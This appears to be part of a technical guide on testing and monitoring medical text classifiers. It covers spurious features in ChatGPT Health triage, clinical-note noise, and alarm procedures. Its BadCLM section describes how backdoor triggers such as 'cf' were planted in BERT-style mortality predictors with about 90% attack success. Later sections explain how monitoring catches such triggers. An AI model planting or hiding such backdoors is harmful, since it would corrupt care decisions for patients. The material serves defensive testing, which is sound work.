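Two options for each of the four features give 2⁴ = 16 conditions, and the researchers collected one response per case in each condition, 960 in total. This factorial design can test all four features at once, because the responses with and without any one feature are balanced on the other three. The prompt required a one-letter answer, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department), so ChatGPT Health was working as a language-model classifier.

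Three physicians assigned the correct levels. Half of the vignettes were "clear" cases with one correct level, and the other half were "edge" cases where two neighbouring levels were acceptable. For clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, the researchers counted under-triage, meaning advice less urgent than the correct level. For edge cases, they counted shifts in the recommended level. The table gives both rates with and without each feature.

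| Feature | Under-triage in clear cases | Shifts in edge cases |
|---|---|---|
| Family or friends play down symptoms | 17.9% → 13.4% | 3.3% → 13.3% |
| Trouble getting care | 17.0% → 14.3% | 7.1% → 9.6% |
| Patient described as Black | 14.3% → 17.0% | 9.6% → 7.1% |
| Woman instead of man | 14.3% → 17.0% | 7.5% → 9.2% |

Only the rise from 3.3% to 13.3% was statistically significant after correcting for eight hypothesis tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The raw counts, 8 of 240 responses shifted versus 32 of 240, give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The higher figure comes from a statistical model that allows for some cases being much more prone to shifts than others.

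Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, which is close to an even split, although the abstract says that most were. Of the 32 shifts with anchoring, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. The reassurance from family or friends clearly affected the output, but these results do not show that it regularly made the advice unsafe.

The results for race and sex are inconclusive. The researchers calculate that the difference in under-triage between Black and white patients could be anywhere from about −8 to +14 percentage points. In one vignette about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, ChatGPT Health under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. A gap at least this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.28), so it justifies more tests of that case but is not evidence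 of bias. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) shows that the prompts never described anyone as white, so the test compared a stated race with no stated race. The result might have been different if every prompt had named a race.

In one of seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, a banner directing people to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt had no test results and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones. Normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts less serious, so the added material acted as a spurious feature. The longer prompt also added a table and a sentence about the patient portal, so it is unclear which addition was responsible. In another of the scenarios, the banner appeared more often with test results (16 times) than without them (7 times).

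In most other cases, the test results were legitimate evidence, and including them raised accuracy on clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%. The study's best-known figure, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, measures accuracy and provides little information about the four features. It comes from two scenarios, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. OpenAI may also have changed the system since January 2026.

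### A planted trigger in mortality prediction

Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLM*, planted backdoors in classifiers that use clinical notes from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. The notes came from the MIMIC-III research collection. The researchers trained four models related to BERT, three of which had already been trained on medical or scientific text. They tampered with some of the training notes and changed the training procedure so that parts of each model focused on the trigger. Such an attack requires control over training, so the most obvious risk for a hospital is using a finished model from an untrustworthy supplier.

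The table compares the models with and without the backdoor. AUROC here measures how well a classifier ranks patients who died above those who survived.

| Model | AUROC on clean notes, no backdoor | AUROC on clean notes, with backdoor | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 88% |
| BioRoberta | 0.83 | 0.86 | 91% |
| BioBERT | 0.76 | 0.75 | 90% |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.79 | 0.79 | 91% |

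The backdoor hardly affected how well the models did on clean notes.

On ClinicalBERT, the attack worked 90.3% of the time both from "death" to "alive" and from "alive" to "death". The second result is much stronger evidence that the trigger works. Only 359 of the 3,107 test cases ended in death, and the classifier for the first attack got about 326 clean cases wrong. If most of those errors were deaths labelled "alive", many of the triggered notes would have received the attacker's label without the trigger. In the other direction, at most about 12% of survivors could have been misclassified without the trigger, so the trigger must account for nearly all of the 90.3%. The AUROC on clean notes differed between the two attacks, at 0.75 and 0.91, and the direction of the attack does not obviously explain such a large gap.

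BadCLM is a laboratory demonstration on archived notes, and Lyu and colleagues describe no case of such an attack in a hospital. It shows that the attack is possible, but not how likely it is.

Lyu and colleagues give "cf" as one example of a trigger. The string is meaningless in film reviews, but in medical notes it can stand for cystic fibrosis. A tester who finds that "cf" changes a prediction would need a clinician to check whether it refers to a diagnosis in that note or has no reason to be there.

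### Why a clinician has to decide

A word can be good evidence in one hospital and a shortcut in another, even if a test gives identical numbers in both. Two invented examples show why.

Suppose a classifier identifies patients with type 2 diabetes, and deleting "metformin" from a note lowers the predicted probability of diabetes by 0.40. This is reasonable in a general practice, where doctors prescribe metformin mostly for diabetes. A gynaecology clinic may prescribe it mainly for polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder. If the classifier predicts diabetes from the drug alone, it will mislabel many of that clinic's patients. A gynaecologist would expect it to use a recorded diagnosis or a high blood sugar level.

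The second example is a template line, "Sepsis pathway started", in notes that a classifier ranks by urgency. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. At one hospital, a nurse adds the line after examining a patient and suspecting sepsis. Deleting it removes a clinical finding, so the correct label may change and the deletion is not a valid removal test. At another hospital, the software adds the line to every note written at night. Night-time patients are urgent more often, so the line predicts the label there too, but it is added regardless of the patient's condition. Deleting it should leave the prediction unchanged. A classifier that relies on it would rank a minor injury, such as a sprained ankle, as more urgent at night.

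A clinician may not know that the software inserts the line automatically, but a clerk may. It is best to record their judgement and reasons before running the test, because people who have already seen a large shift may more easily invent reasons for or against the feature.

The judgement must also be made separately for each label. The pig trial shows what can happen when a general rule, such as ignoring all words about animals, applies to every label. Even for one label, the judgement can depend on how the hospital will use the prediction. A referral to palliative care is strong evidence that a patient may die soon, so a manager estimating how many beds the hospital will need can reasonably use it. A doctor looking for patients whose decline nobody has noticed learns little from it, because a colleague has already recognised how ill the patient is.

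## Realistic noise in medical text

Hospital notes contain errors and odd wording before any tester edits them. A classifier that changes its answer when "chest pain" becomes "chets pain" is unreliable, even if it ignores every template phrase. Noise also complicates the other tests, because when an edit changes a prediction, the tester needs to know how much an ordinary typing error would have changed it.

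### Where noise comes from

| Source | Effect on the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried typing | Swapped, missing or doubled letters | "chets pain" |
| Abbreviation | One short form for several terms | "MS" for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis |
| Dictation | Words that sound alike | "heal pain" for "heel pain" |
| Scanning | Confused letter shapes, split or joined words | "bum on left hand" for "burn on left hand" |
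| Redaction | Missing names and dates, sometimes other words | "Seen by [removed]" |
| Patients' own messages | Misspellings, everyday terms, emotion | "omg my chest feels kinda tight" |

Some noise in medical text is normal usage. Cardiologists normally abbreviate mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as "MS", and a classifier for cardiology notes should handle that. But when a scanner turns "burn" into "bum", the meaning of the text changes, so a wrong label is weak evidence against the classifier.

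*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that about 14% of health-related searches contain typing errors. Searches are only a few words long, so the share of full clinical notes with at least one error is probably much higher, though a hospital would need to measure its own rate to know it.

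### Building a noise generator

A noise generator is a program that adds errors to clean texts, so that the tester can compare predictions for the same note with and without them. The best model for it is the hospital's own mistakes:

1. Draw a random sample of notes from each source, such as typed, dictated and scanned notes.
2. Have two people mark every error and write down the intended word.
3. Count each type of error per 1,000 words, and keep the list of intended and actual spellings.
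4. Add errors from that list to clean notes at the measured rates.
5. Have clinicians check that the noisy notes still mean the same.

Suppose 200 typed notes of 150 words each contain 450 errors. That is 15 errors per 1,000 words, or 2.25 per note. If errors occurred independently, about 10% of the notes would have none (e^−2.25 ≈ 0.105). If 80 of the 200 notes (40%) have none, the errors cluster, perhaps because a few people type badly or because night shifts are busier. In that case, the generator should pick a real note at random, take its error rate, and apply that rate to the clean note. With a single average rate, it would rarely produce the very badly typed notes that are most likely to be misclassified.

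Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, provide a useful starting list of error types. The models they tested are now of mainly historical interest, but people still make the same errors. Seven of their edits change letters: they delete, insert or repeat a letter, swap two neighbours, hit an adjacent key, change capitals, or substitute a common misspelling. Nine others change words:

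- replacing a phrase with its abbreviation, or expanding an abbreviation;
- deleting, repeating or reordering words;
- substituting a synonym;
- changing a verb's tense, or using a plural verb with a singular subject and vice versa;
- adding or removing a negation.

Negation reverses the meaning of a text, so it does not belong in a noise generator. Moradi and colleagues included negation to test whether the models would change their answers when they should.

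Ten people with medical training then judged 50 edited texts. A majority of the judges found 87% of the 30 texts with letter-level or safer word-level edits understandable and unchanged in meaning. Only 30% of the 20 texts with negations, synonyms, or deleted or reordered words passed, and 40% no longer made sense. One synonym edit changed "able to tolerate procedure" to "able to tolerate therapy". The judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a single reader is not enough for this check.

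Even a generally safe type of edit can change a note's meaning. For example, swapping two letters turns "no chest pain" into "on chest pain". Clinicians can catch such cases by labelling a sample of noisy notes without seeing the originals. If their label differs from the original label, the tester should leave that note out of the comparison.

An invented error rate can also damage the most important words too rarely. *The Signal in the Noise* (Hassan, Wong and Woh, 2026) simulates scanning errors by damaging a word of L letters with probability 0.15/√L. Half of the errors substitute a character, a quarter delete one and a quarter insert one. The formula gives "dose" a 7.5% chance of damage and "hydroxychloroquine" only 3.5%. Real scanning errors probably affect long words more often, since every letter is another chance for a mistake. A scanner that misread 1% of letters independently would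 damage 3.9% of four-letter words and 16.5% of eighteen-letter ones. Drug names and diagnoses tend to be long, so the formula may understate the harm. Hassan and colleagues describe it as a controlled stress test and do not claim that it reproduces real errors exactly.

### How much accuracy noise costs

Moradi and colleagues found that small amounts of noise greatly reduced accuracy. One of their tasks, MedNLI, uses pairs of sentences from hospital notes and the same three labels as MNLI. ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on such notes, labelled 82.4% of the original pairs correctly. One letter-level edit per pair lowered its accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on average, and four edits lowered it by 12.2. Replacing phrases with standard abbreviations lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, although any doctor would read "SOB" as "shortness of breath". In one pair, the first sentence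 reported no remaining symptoms and the second reported severe abdominal pain. ClinicalBERT correctly labelled the original pair a contradiction, but mislabelled it after edits changed "symptoms" to "symtpoms" and "severe" to "seveer".

Joshi and colleagues tested newer models with far more noise and got mixed results. They used a GPT model from OpenAI, Meta's Llama, and BlueBERT, a medical version of BERT. All three classified the sentiment of tweets and the disease category of medical abstracts, and GPT and Llama also answered questions about medical notes. The researchers damaged 10%, 30% or 50% of the characters, replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the words with similar-sounding ones, or removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. The table counts the results for each type of noise.

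| Noise | Score rose | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Removing words, which the paper calls redaction, did the most harm and caused the four largest falls. Even a good classifier should show some decline here, because removing half the words may also remove the evidence for the correct label. Misspelt words usually remain at least partly recognisable.

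Scores fell on average as noise increased, but not steadily in every case. The paper's abstract reports improvements in 38 of 270 scenarios (14%), but it counts each performance measure separately, so one classification result contributes four scenarios. With one measure per result, as in the table, only 5 of 72 results (7%) improved. GPT accounted for 34 of the 38 improvements and 12 of the 15 largest falls among the 270 scenarios, so it was the least stable model.

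A higher score on noisy text can mislead. One abstract about gallbladder cancer had the label "digestive system disease", but the model classified it as "neoplasm" (a tumour). When noise damaged "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the expected label, which looked like an improvement. However, gallbladder cancer is both a tumour and a digestive disease, so the original answer was reasonable. The noise had removed good evidence for that answer, as a badly designed removal test can.

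Hassan and colleagues report much smaller losses. They trained a simple word-based classifier to sort 10,000 titles and abstracts about COVID-19 into prevention, treatment and epidemiology. They also built a spelling corrector and compared four conditions by macro-F1, the average F1 score over the three topics.

| Condition | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Clean text | 0.7732 |
| Noisy text | 0.7654 |
| Noisy text after correction | 0.7717 |
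| Clean text after correction | 0.7721 |

The noise lowered performance by less than one point. The corrector recovered about 80% of that loss, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.01 to 1.22 points. The fourth condition is worth copying in any test of a corrector because it measures how much the corrector harms texts that needed no correction, which here was about 0.1 points.

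A program had assigned the topic labels using weighted keywords, and had excluded texts with ties or too little evidence. A word-based classifier can do well on such labels by relearning the keyword list, so the experiment mainly shows that keywords remain usable evidence under mild noise. It gives little indication of how the classifier would do on labels from experts. Hassan and colleagues also labelled 103 abstracts by hand and classified them with BioBERT. Correcting the scanned text made no clear difference to accuracy, but each abstract accounts for about one percentage point, so the test could easily have missed a small effect.

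*Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis of Colonoscopy and Histopathology* (Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues, 2026) studied colonoscopy reports from two English hospital trusts, using a noise level closer to that of ordinary typing. Phi-4, a language model from Microsoft, extracted facts about each patient's polyps. Fixed rules from British guidelines then determined whether and when the patient needed another colonoscopy. On clean reports, the recommendations were correct for 96 of 100 patients at one trust and 93 of 100 at the other.

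The researchers then added one to five errors per report, including swapped letters, split words and changed capitals. The scores for the extracted facts fell only modestly. Scores for diagnosis and specimen type stayed stable, while those for polyp size were the most sensitive. Size helps decide whether a polyp counts as advanced, so an error in size can change the recommendation.

Zecevic and colleagues deliberately damaged "polyp", "adenoma" and "dysplasia", but guaranteed only that this happened at least once in each noisy test set. One damaged "adenoma" among 100 reports can barely change the average score, even if the model always fails when that word is damaged. A stronger test would damage each key term in every report that contains it, and compare the results with those from equal damage to unimportant words.

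### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the classifiers, tasks and damaged words all differed. A long abstract usually names its topic several times, so one misspelling removes little information. A single word may determine the label of a short sentence in MedNLI or of many one-line triage notes.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the clearest evidence on which words matter, though its questions are not medical. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues took arithmetic problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and swapped letters either in the part needed for the answer or in an equally long irrelevant part. Damage to the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for the irrelevant part. In a separate analysis, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when the damage affected a number, and 33% when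 it did not. A reader can tell from the rest of a report that "adenmoa" means "adenoma", but nothing in the report may reveal that "2 mm" was originally "12 mm". This probably explains why polyp size was the weak point in the colonoscopy study.

The form of the error also matters because language models split text into tokens, which are common words and pieces of words. "Problem" may be one token, but "porblem" breaks into several unusual pieces. Zhu and colleagues found that these pieces draw the model's attention away from the rest of the text. ClinicalELMo, one of the older models that Moradi and colleagues tested, builds words from single letters instead. It lost 4.7 points on MedNLI from one letter-level edit, which was less than ClinicalBERT lost, but it was still less accurate overall.

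Errors that produce familiar tokens do less harm. On arithmetic problems, a large Llama model scored 95% on clean text and 79% when 10% of the words had swapped letters. It scored 91% with errors like those from scanning and 93% with sound-alike words. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, none of these errors lowered its score. Each figure comes from only 100 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. With swapped letters, four smaller models lost 5 to 9 points on the yes-or-no questions and 20 to 28 points on arithmetic. Most medical classification is probably more like the yes-or-no questions, except where the label depends on a dose, a date or a laboratory value.

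Using a more capable model does not necessarily solve the problem. GPT-5.4 averaged 90.8% on the four clean tests and 81.5% when 10% of the words had an adjacent-key error. With extended reasoning on, its average fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

Correcting the text first is not a safe default either. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, a spelling checker recovered 30% of the loss from adjacent-key errors on yes-or-no questions, but made the results worse when letters were swapped. When a model had to repair its own input, accuracy on these questions dropped from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote passages that the questions depended on. Hassan and colleagues' much more cautious corrector leaves alone words of up to three letters and codes such as "IL-6", and changes other words only when the evidence is strong. In a separate test, it fixed 94.6% of the planted errors and damaged none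 of the correct words used as controls. Hassan and colleagues also recommend keeping the raw text. Testers also need it, because a corrector could erase a misspelt trigger before anyone sees it.

### Patient messages and self-management advice

Noise can also push predictions in a particular direction. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, asked four language models for advice on messages from patients: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. They used 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from the website Reddit, after excluding conditions specific to one sex. Each message had nine altered versions:

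- Llama-3-8B swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases ("I think", "maybe") or added colourful ones ("Oh god", "really").
- Fixed rules replaced full stops with exclamation marks, put everything in capitals or in lower case, added or replaced letters at 3% of positions, or inserted extra spaces and line breaks at 1.5% of positions.

At a rate of 3%, about one five-letter word in seven contains an error, which is a lot for a message but still readable.

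The models answered in free text, which Llama-3-8B converted into yes-or-no labels, such as whether the patient should manage the problem at home and whether they should see a clinician. Language models can answer the same message differently each time, so the researchers also had the models answer the original messages again. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the advice changed when a message was altered than when it was repeated unaltered.

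| Alteration | Any change in self-management advice | Change to self-management | Visit no longer recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
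| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

All of these increases are statistically significant except the 1.0 for typing errors. Colourful language had the largest effect on self-management advice. It also raised the rate of wrong changes to self-management, as judged against clinicians' answers, by 5.9 points, compared with 1.8 points for typing errors.

Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that the alterations reduce care, but the second column of figures counts only changes towards self-management. Subtracting it from the first gives the changes away from self-management, provided that both rates cover all cases, as their definitions suggest. For typing errors, the changes away from self-management come to about 6 points, so on balance these errors led to less self-management advice. Uncertain language had the same net effect, and for colourful language the two directions nearly cancelled out. Lower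 case produced a clear net shift towards self-management, with 5.2 points in that direction and 0.8 in the other. The figures for visits are more consistent. By the same subtraction, all nine alterations produced a net shift away from recommending a visit.

The advice on visits also changed more for women than for men under most alterations. With extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients. This comparison involves different patients with different illnesses, so gender may not be the whole explanation. The swapped-gender messages are better evidence because each case is compared with itself.

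In a further experiment, the models had to diagnose 1,333 medical cases, some presented as conversations. The researchers left out the uncertain and colourful versions because clinicians had written the cases. Each of the other seven alterations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 5% to 9%.

Two details limit what these results show about the effect of noise alone. "I think I've developed a rash" expresses doubt about the symptom, so a doctor might reasonably respond differently. The printed example of extra spaces also contains the stray word "male" twice, although the patient is female. This may be a printing error, but if the models received the same text, more than the spacing changed.

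### When noise is a spurious feature

Gourabathina and colleagues chose their alterations to represent groups of patients. For example, typing errors and extra spaces represent people with limited English or little experience with technology. The team took these links between noise and patient group from earlier research and did not measure them in the messages. If such a link exists in a hospital's training notes, a classifier can learn to use the noise itself to make predictions.

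Suppose the hospital's staff type emergency notes in a hurry. Of the 4,000 urgent training notes, 2,400 contain a misspelling, compared with 1,800 of the 6,000 routine ones. A note with a misspelling then has a 57% chance of being urgent, and a note without one has a 28% chance. This makes misspelling a spurious feature, and a classifier that relies on it would underrate the urgency of carefully typed emergency notes. Scanning errors from one clinic or redaction marks from one archive could become spurious features in the same way.

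A list of important words may not reveal that a classifier relies on spelling errors, because each misspelling is rare. The tester can instead count errors by label, site and patient group, then run a removal test that corrects the spelling and changes nothing else. Adding errors to clean notes also helps, starting with only words that don't bear on the label. The table gives invented probabilities of "urgent" for two classifiers, one that is merely fragile and one that has learned to associate errors with urgency.

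| Version of the note | Fragile, urgent note | Fragile, routine note | Relies on errors, urgent note | Relies on errors, routine note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Errors only in "Dictated but not read" | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Errors in the symptoms | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.37 |

When errors affect the symptoms, the fragile classifier loses evidence, so its probabilities for both notes move towards the middle. The second classifier gives both notes a higher probability of "urgent", even when the errors don't affect the symptoms. Averaging predictions over urgent and routine notes would obscure this difference, so the tester should report the two groups separately.

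Retraining with generated errors may weaken the association if the tester adds enough of them to the routine notes to make the two groups' error rates equal. Adding the same number to both groups would leave part of the original difference. The types of error need to match too, or the classifier could learn to tell generated errors from real ones.

Noise also affects tests for other features. A rule that searches for "Seen in Clinic B" will miss "Seen in Clinc B", so it undercounts the phrase in the training notes and leaves some copies in place during a removal test. Allowing one or two wrong letters would catch most of these copies, but it would also match "Seen in Clinic D", so someone has to read the matches before deleting them.

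## Monitoring a medical text classifier in use

A classifier that passed every test at release can start to fail months later, even if nobody changes it. The hospital may change a template, buy new dictation software or begin receiving notes from another site. If the classifier runs on a supplier's language model, the supplier may update it. Monitoring means repeating the tests while the classifier is in use, with a plan for what to do if one shows a problem.

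### A procedure in six steps

1. Before release, agree with clinicians on a list of features that must not affect each label.
2. Run removal tests on those features at release and after every update.
3. Each day, run a stability test on a random sample of incoming notes.
4. For each flagged note, find the words that kept the prediction the same.
5. Ask a clinician whether those words justify the label.
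6. Act on the answer, and record it.

The list in step 1 might include "Seen in Clinic B", the clinic's telephone number, spelling mistakes, and the patient's gender where it is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Someone who manages the hospital's software should help write the list. It should also include a few edits that must change the prediction, such as changing "no chest pain" to "severe chest pain".

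Removal tests take little compute: testing twelve features on 200 notes each, with an original, an edited copy and a control edit for every note, requires 7,200 classifications per update. Using the same notes every time lets the tester compare the new version with the old one note by note. However, twelve tests at the usual significance threshold of 0.05 produce 0.6 false alarms per update on average, or about seven a year with monthly updates. To limit false alarms, the tester can set a minimum effect in advance, for example a mean shift in probability at least 0.05 larger than the control edit's, and investigate only significant effects at least that large.

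A supplier may also change its model without telling the hospital. The tester can detect this by sending the same 50 notes to the classifier every day and comparing the probabilities with earlier ones. Some language models give slightly different outputs for identical inputs, so the tester first needs to measure that variation. A change larger than this is a reason to repeat the removal tests.

In steps 3 and 4, the tester flags the notes whose scrambled copies have the lowest entropy, then runs removal tests on the words that seem to keep the prediction stable. Many flags will involve a legitimate word such as "metastatic". The hospital can keep a list of words that clinicians have accepted for a given label and type of note to speed up later reviews. It should not automatically close flags for accepted words, because a note can contain both an accepted word and a trigger.

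The record for each flag should include the classifier's version, the threshold, the words, the clinician's judgement and the action taken. Without the version number, nobody can later work out which patients a faulty release affected.

### Which parts studies have tested

Researchers have tested the parts of this procedure separately, but the six-step combination, the control series and most of the responses described below are proposals. Ravuru and Srivastava showed that removal tests can identify features a classifier uses, but they worked with sentence pairs and online comments. Sakib and colleagues ran similar tests on discharge summaries but reported no control edits. The word-replacement test gave mixed results for Gao and colleagues and for Yang and colleagues, and neither group used hospital notes. A hospital therefore has to measure the error rates on its own text before it can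 rely on step 3.

A hospital should also compare the classifier's outputs with what should have happened to patients, because perturbation tests don't measure accuracy. In the colonoscopy study by Zecevic and colleagues, a gastroenterologist who had not seen the tool's recommendations read the complete records of 127 patients and decided when each should have had a follow-up. The researchers compared these decisions with both the tool's recommendations and the hospital's actual bookings. The study used past records to validate the tool, not to monitor it in use, but a hospital could repeat the same audit every few months.

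### How noise disturbs each test

Typing, dictation and scanning errors in notes cause extra label changes in removal tests. When errors garble the names of symptoms, the classifier has less evidence, so more notes fall close to the decision boundary, where even a harmless edit can change the label. The table gives an invented example for 200 notes from Clinic B.

| Notes | Labels changed by deleting the phrase | Labels changed by the control edit | Difference |
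|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| Many dictation errors | 30 | 16 | 14 |

If the hospital had decided to investigate whenever deleting the phrase changed more than 25 labels, the dictation errors would have caused a false alarm. The control edit shows that the phrase has the same net effect as before. This comparison works only if all three versions of a note contain the same errors. A tester who adds artificial errors should therefore add them once, then make both edits to that noisy copy. Adding new errors to each version would produce label changes that neither edit caused.

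Noise can raise or lower the entropy measured in a stability test. If garbled words make the classifier less confident, the entropy of all notes rises, fewer notes fall below the threshold, and the test misses more triggers. If the classifier confidently labels garbled text "routine", the entropy falls and the test flags more harmless notes. A tester has to measure which effect occurs.

Noise can also damage the trigger. If errors fall independently and arise after someone inserts the trigger, a fourteen-word trigger sentence stays intact in about 81% of notes at 15 errors per 1,000 words, and in about 49% at 50 errors per 1,000 words. A trigger pasted into a finished note would not contain these errors. A damaged trigger may stop working, in which case the note is harmless, but the attack can still succeed on other notes. The tester therefore sees fewer examples of a problem that remains.

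Calibrating on text with the same noise as the notes at the deployment site remedies all of these effects. After an alarm, last week's notes may contain the trigger or template phrase that caused it, so it is safer to take old notes that people have already checked, add errors at the currently measured rates, and set the threshold using the result.

Recalibration restores the false-alarm rate but not necessarily the miss rate. If noise has lowered the scores of clean notes, the new threshold will be lower too, and some triggered notes that the old threshold would have caught will go undetected. The tester can measure the increase in misses by adding the same noise to notes with a planted trigger and running them through a test classifier trained to respond to that trigger.

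### Setting a weekly alarm

Suppose the hospital receives 1,000 notes a day and screens one in ten. With 100 scrambled copies of each screened note, this takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 extra classifications a day. Gao and colleagues found that 20 copies were enough for their two collections. If that also holds for the hospital's notes, the same number of classifications would cover half of all notes but produce five times as many flags to review.

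At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the hospital can expect three flags a day, or 21 among the 700 notes it screens in a week. The weekly count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(700 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 4.5. A common rule in industrial quality control sets an upper limit three standard deviations above the expected count, which here is 21 + 13.5 = 34.5, so the alarm goes off at 35 flags or more. If nothing has changed, chance alone will set it off about once in seven years.

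Now suppose a new dictation system raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, although the classifier has not changed and nobody has attacked it. The expected count becomes 700 × 0.05 = 35, so the alarm has a slightly better than even chance of going off in any given week, and about a 95% chance within four weeks. If the rate rose only to 4%, the alarm would take about nine weeks on average to go off.

A trigger could produce the same count. If 2% of the screened notes contained one and the test caught 98% of those, the hospital would see about 14 triggered notes and 21 false alarms a week, again close to 35 in total.

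The hospital also needs a lower limit. Three standard deviations below 21 is about 7.5, so a week with seven flags or fewer is also unusual. So few flags may mean that noise has made the classifier less confident about everything and that triggered notes are now passing unflagged.

These limits assume that the false-alarm rate is 3% when nothing is wrong. Even with a threshold set from 1,000 calibration notes, the real rate could be from about 2% to 4%, or 14 to 29 flags a week. Before switching on the alarm, the hospital can instead count flags for about ten weeks, have clinicians check them, and calculate the limits from the observed average. Ten weeks provide 7,000 screened notes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

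A weekly count is a poor way to catch a rare trigger. If one note in 10,000 contains a trigger, the sample will include such a note about once every 14 weeks, and that note will add only one flag to the usual 21. The count can detect a change that affects many notes, but for rare triggers the hospital depends on someone reading each flag, and it may have to screen more than one note in ten.

### Telling noise from a trigger

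After an alarm, the tester can find the cause with a control series, a set of notes known to be free of the problem. Suppose the tester has 700 checked notes from the archive. The tester leaves one copy of the set unchanged, adds errors like those of the new dictation system to another, and runs both through the same stability test and threshold. The table gives the expected number of flags for three possible causes.

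| Cause of the alarm | Incoming notes | Archive notes | Archive notes with dictation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation errors | 35 | 21 | 35 |
| A trigger or new template phrase | 35 | 21 | 21 |
| A change in the classifier | 35 | 35 | 35 |

To get realistic errors, the hospital can ask staff to read a few dozen archive notes aloud into the new system and compare the results with the originals. A noise generator can then add the same types of errors at the same rates to all 700 notes.

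The two archive sets contain the same notes, so the tester should compare them in pairs. Suppose the errors cause the test to flag 18 notes that it had passed and to pass 4 that it had flagged, raising the number of flagged notes from 21 to 35. If the errors made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur about four times in 1,000. Treating the two sets as unrelated samples gives a p-value of 0.06, which many testers would dismiss. The paired comparison also requires scrambling both versions of a note with the same random choices.

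The archive set with errors takes 70,000 classifications, as many as a week of ordinary screening, but the hospital needs to run it only after an alarm or when it introduces new software.

A matching count doesn't prove that noise is the only cause. If the incoming notes and the noisy archive notes both produce 35 flags out of 700, the real difference between their rates could still be up to 2.3 percentage points in either direction. A trigger in 1% of the notes could go undetected within that margin. Four weeks of data at the same rate narrow it to about 1.1 points. The tester should also compare the words in the flagged notes with those in the rest. Dictation errors will produce many different words, while a trigger will probably produce the same few repeatedly.

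Tracking noise in the text can give an earlier warning. Hassan and colleagues recommend logging how many words their spelling corrector changes in each document and treating an abnormal rate as a sign that the text-extraction software has failed. A hospital could plot this rate next to the weekly flags. The rate would work best for scanning errors, because dictation software mostly replaces one real word with another, and the corrector requires stronger evidence to change a known word. For dictated notes, having someone check a small sample against the recordings every week would be more reliable.

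### Thresholds by site and type of note

Using the same threshold for all types of notes can set off the alarm even when the notes within each type haven't changed. Suppose the test flags 2% of typed notes and 7% of dictated notes at that threshold. The table shows the effect of doctors dictating more of their notes.

| Share of notes dictated | Flags from 700 notes: typed | Dictated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
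| 20% | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| 60% | 6 | 29 | 35 |

The total number of flags reaches the alarm level even though neither the classifier nor the error rate in dictated notes has changed. Before the change, almost half of the flags already came from a fifth of the notes. If each note type had its own threshold, set to give 3% false alarms, the total would stay at 21 whatever the mix of types.

Setting a separate threshold for each clinic requires enough calibration notes from each one. With 100 notes from one clinic and the threshold at the third-lowest score, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%. A small clinic is better off sharing a threshold with clinics that use the same software and write similar notes. The tester can still count each clinic's flags separately and investigate any clinic that regularly gets more than its share.

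### What to do after an alarm

The response depends on the cause and on how many patients it could affect.

| Finding | First response | Lasting repair |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate words explain the flag | Record the judgement | None needed |
| Noise has raised the false-alarm rate | Check some noisy notes for wrong labels | Repair the source of the errors, or recalibrate |
| The classifier relies on a template phrase | People sort the notes that contain it | Retrain and test again |
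| The notes contain a probable trigger | Withdraw the classifier; people sort all notes | Replace the model from a trusted source |

Recalibrating the test does not help patients if the noise has also made the labels less accurate, so the second row starts with the labels. A clinician can sort 100 of the noisy notes without seeing the classifier's answers, and the tester can compare the clinician's labels with the classifier's.

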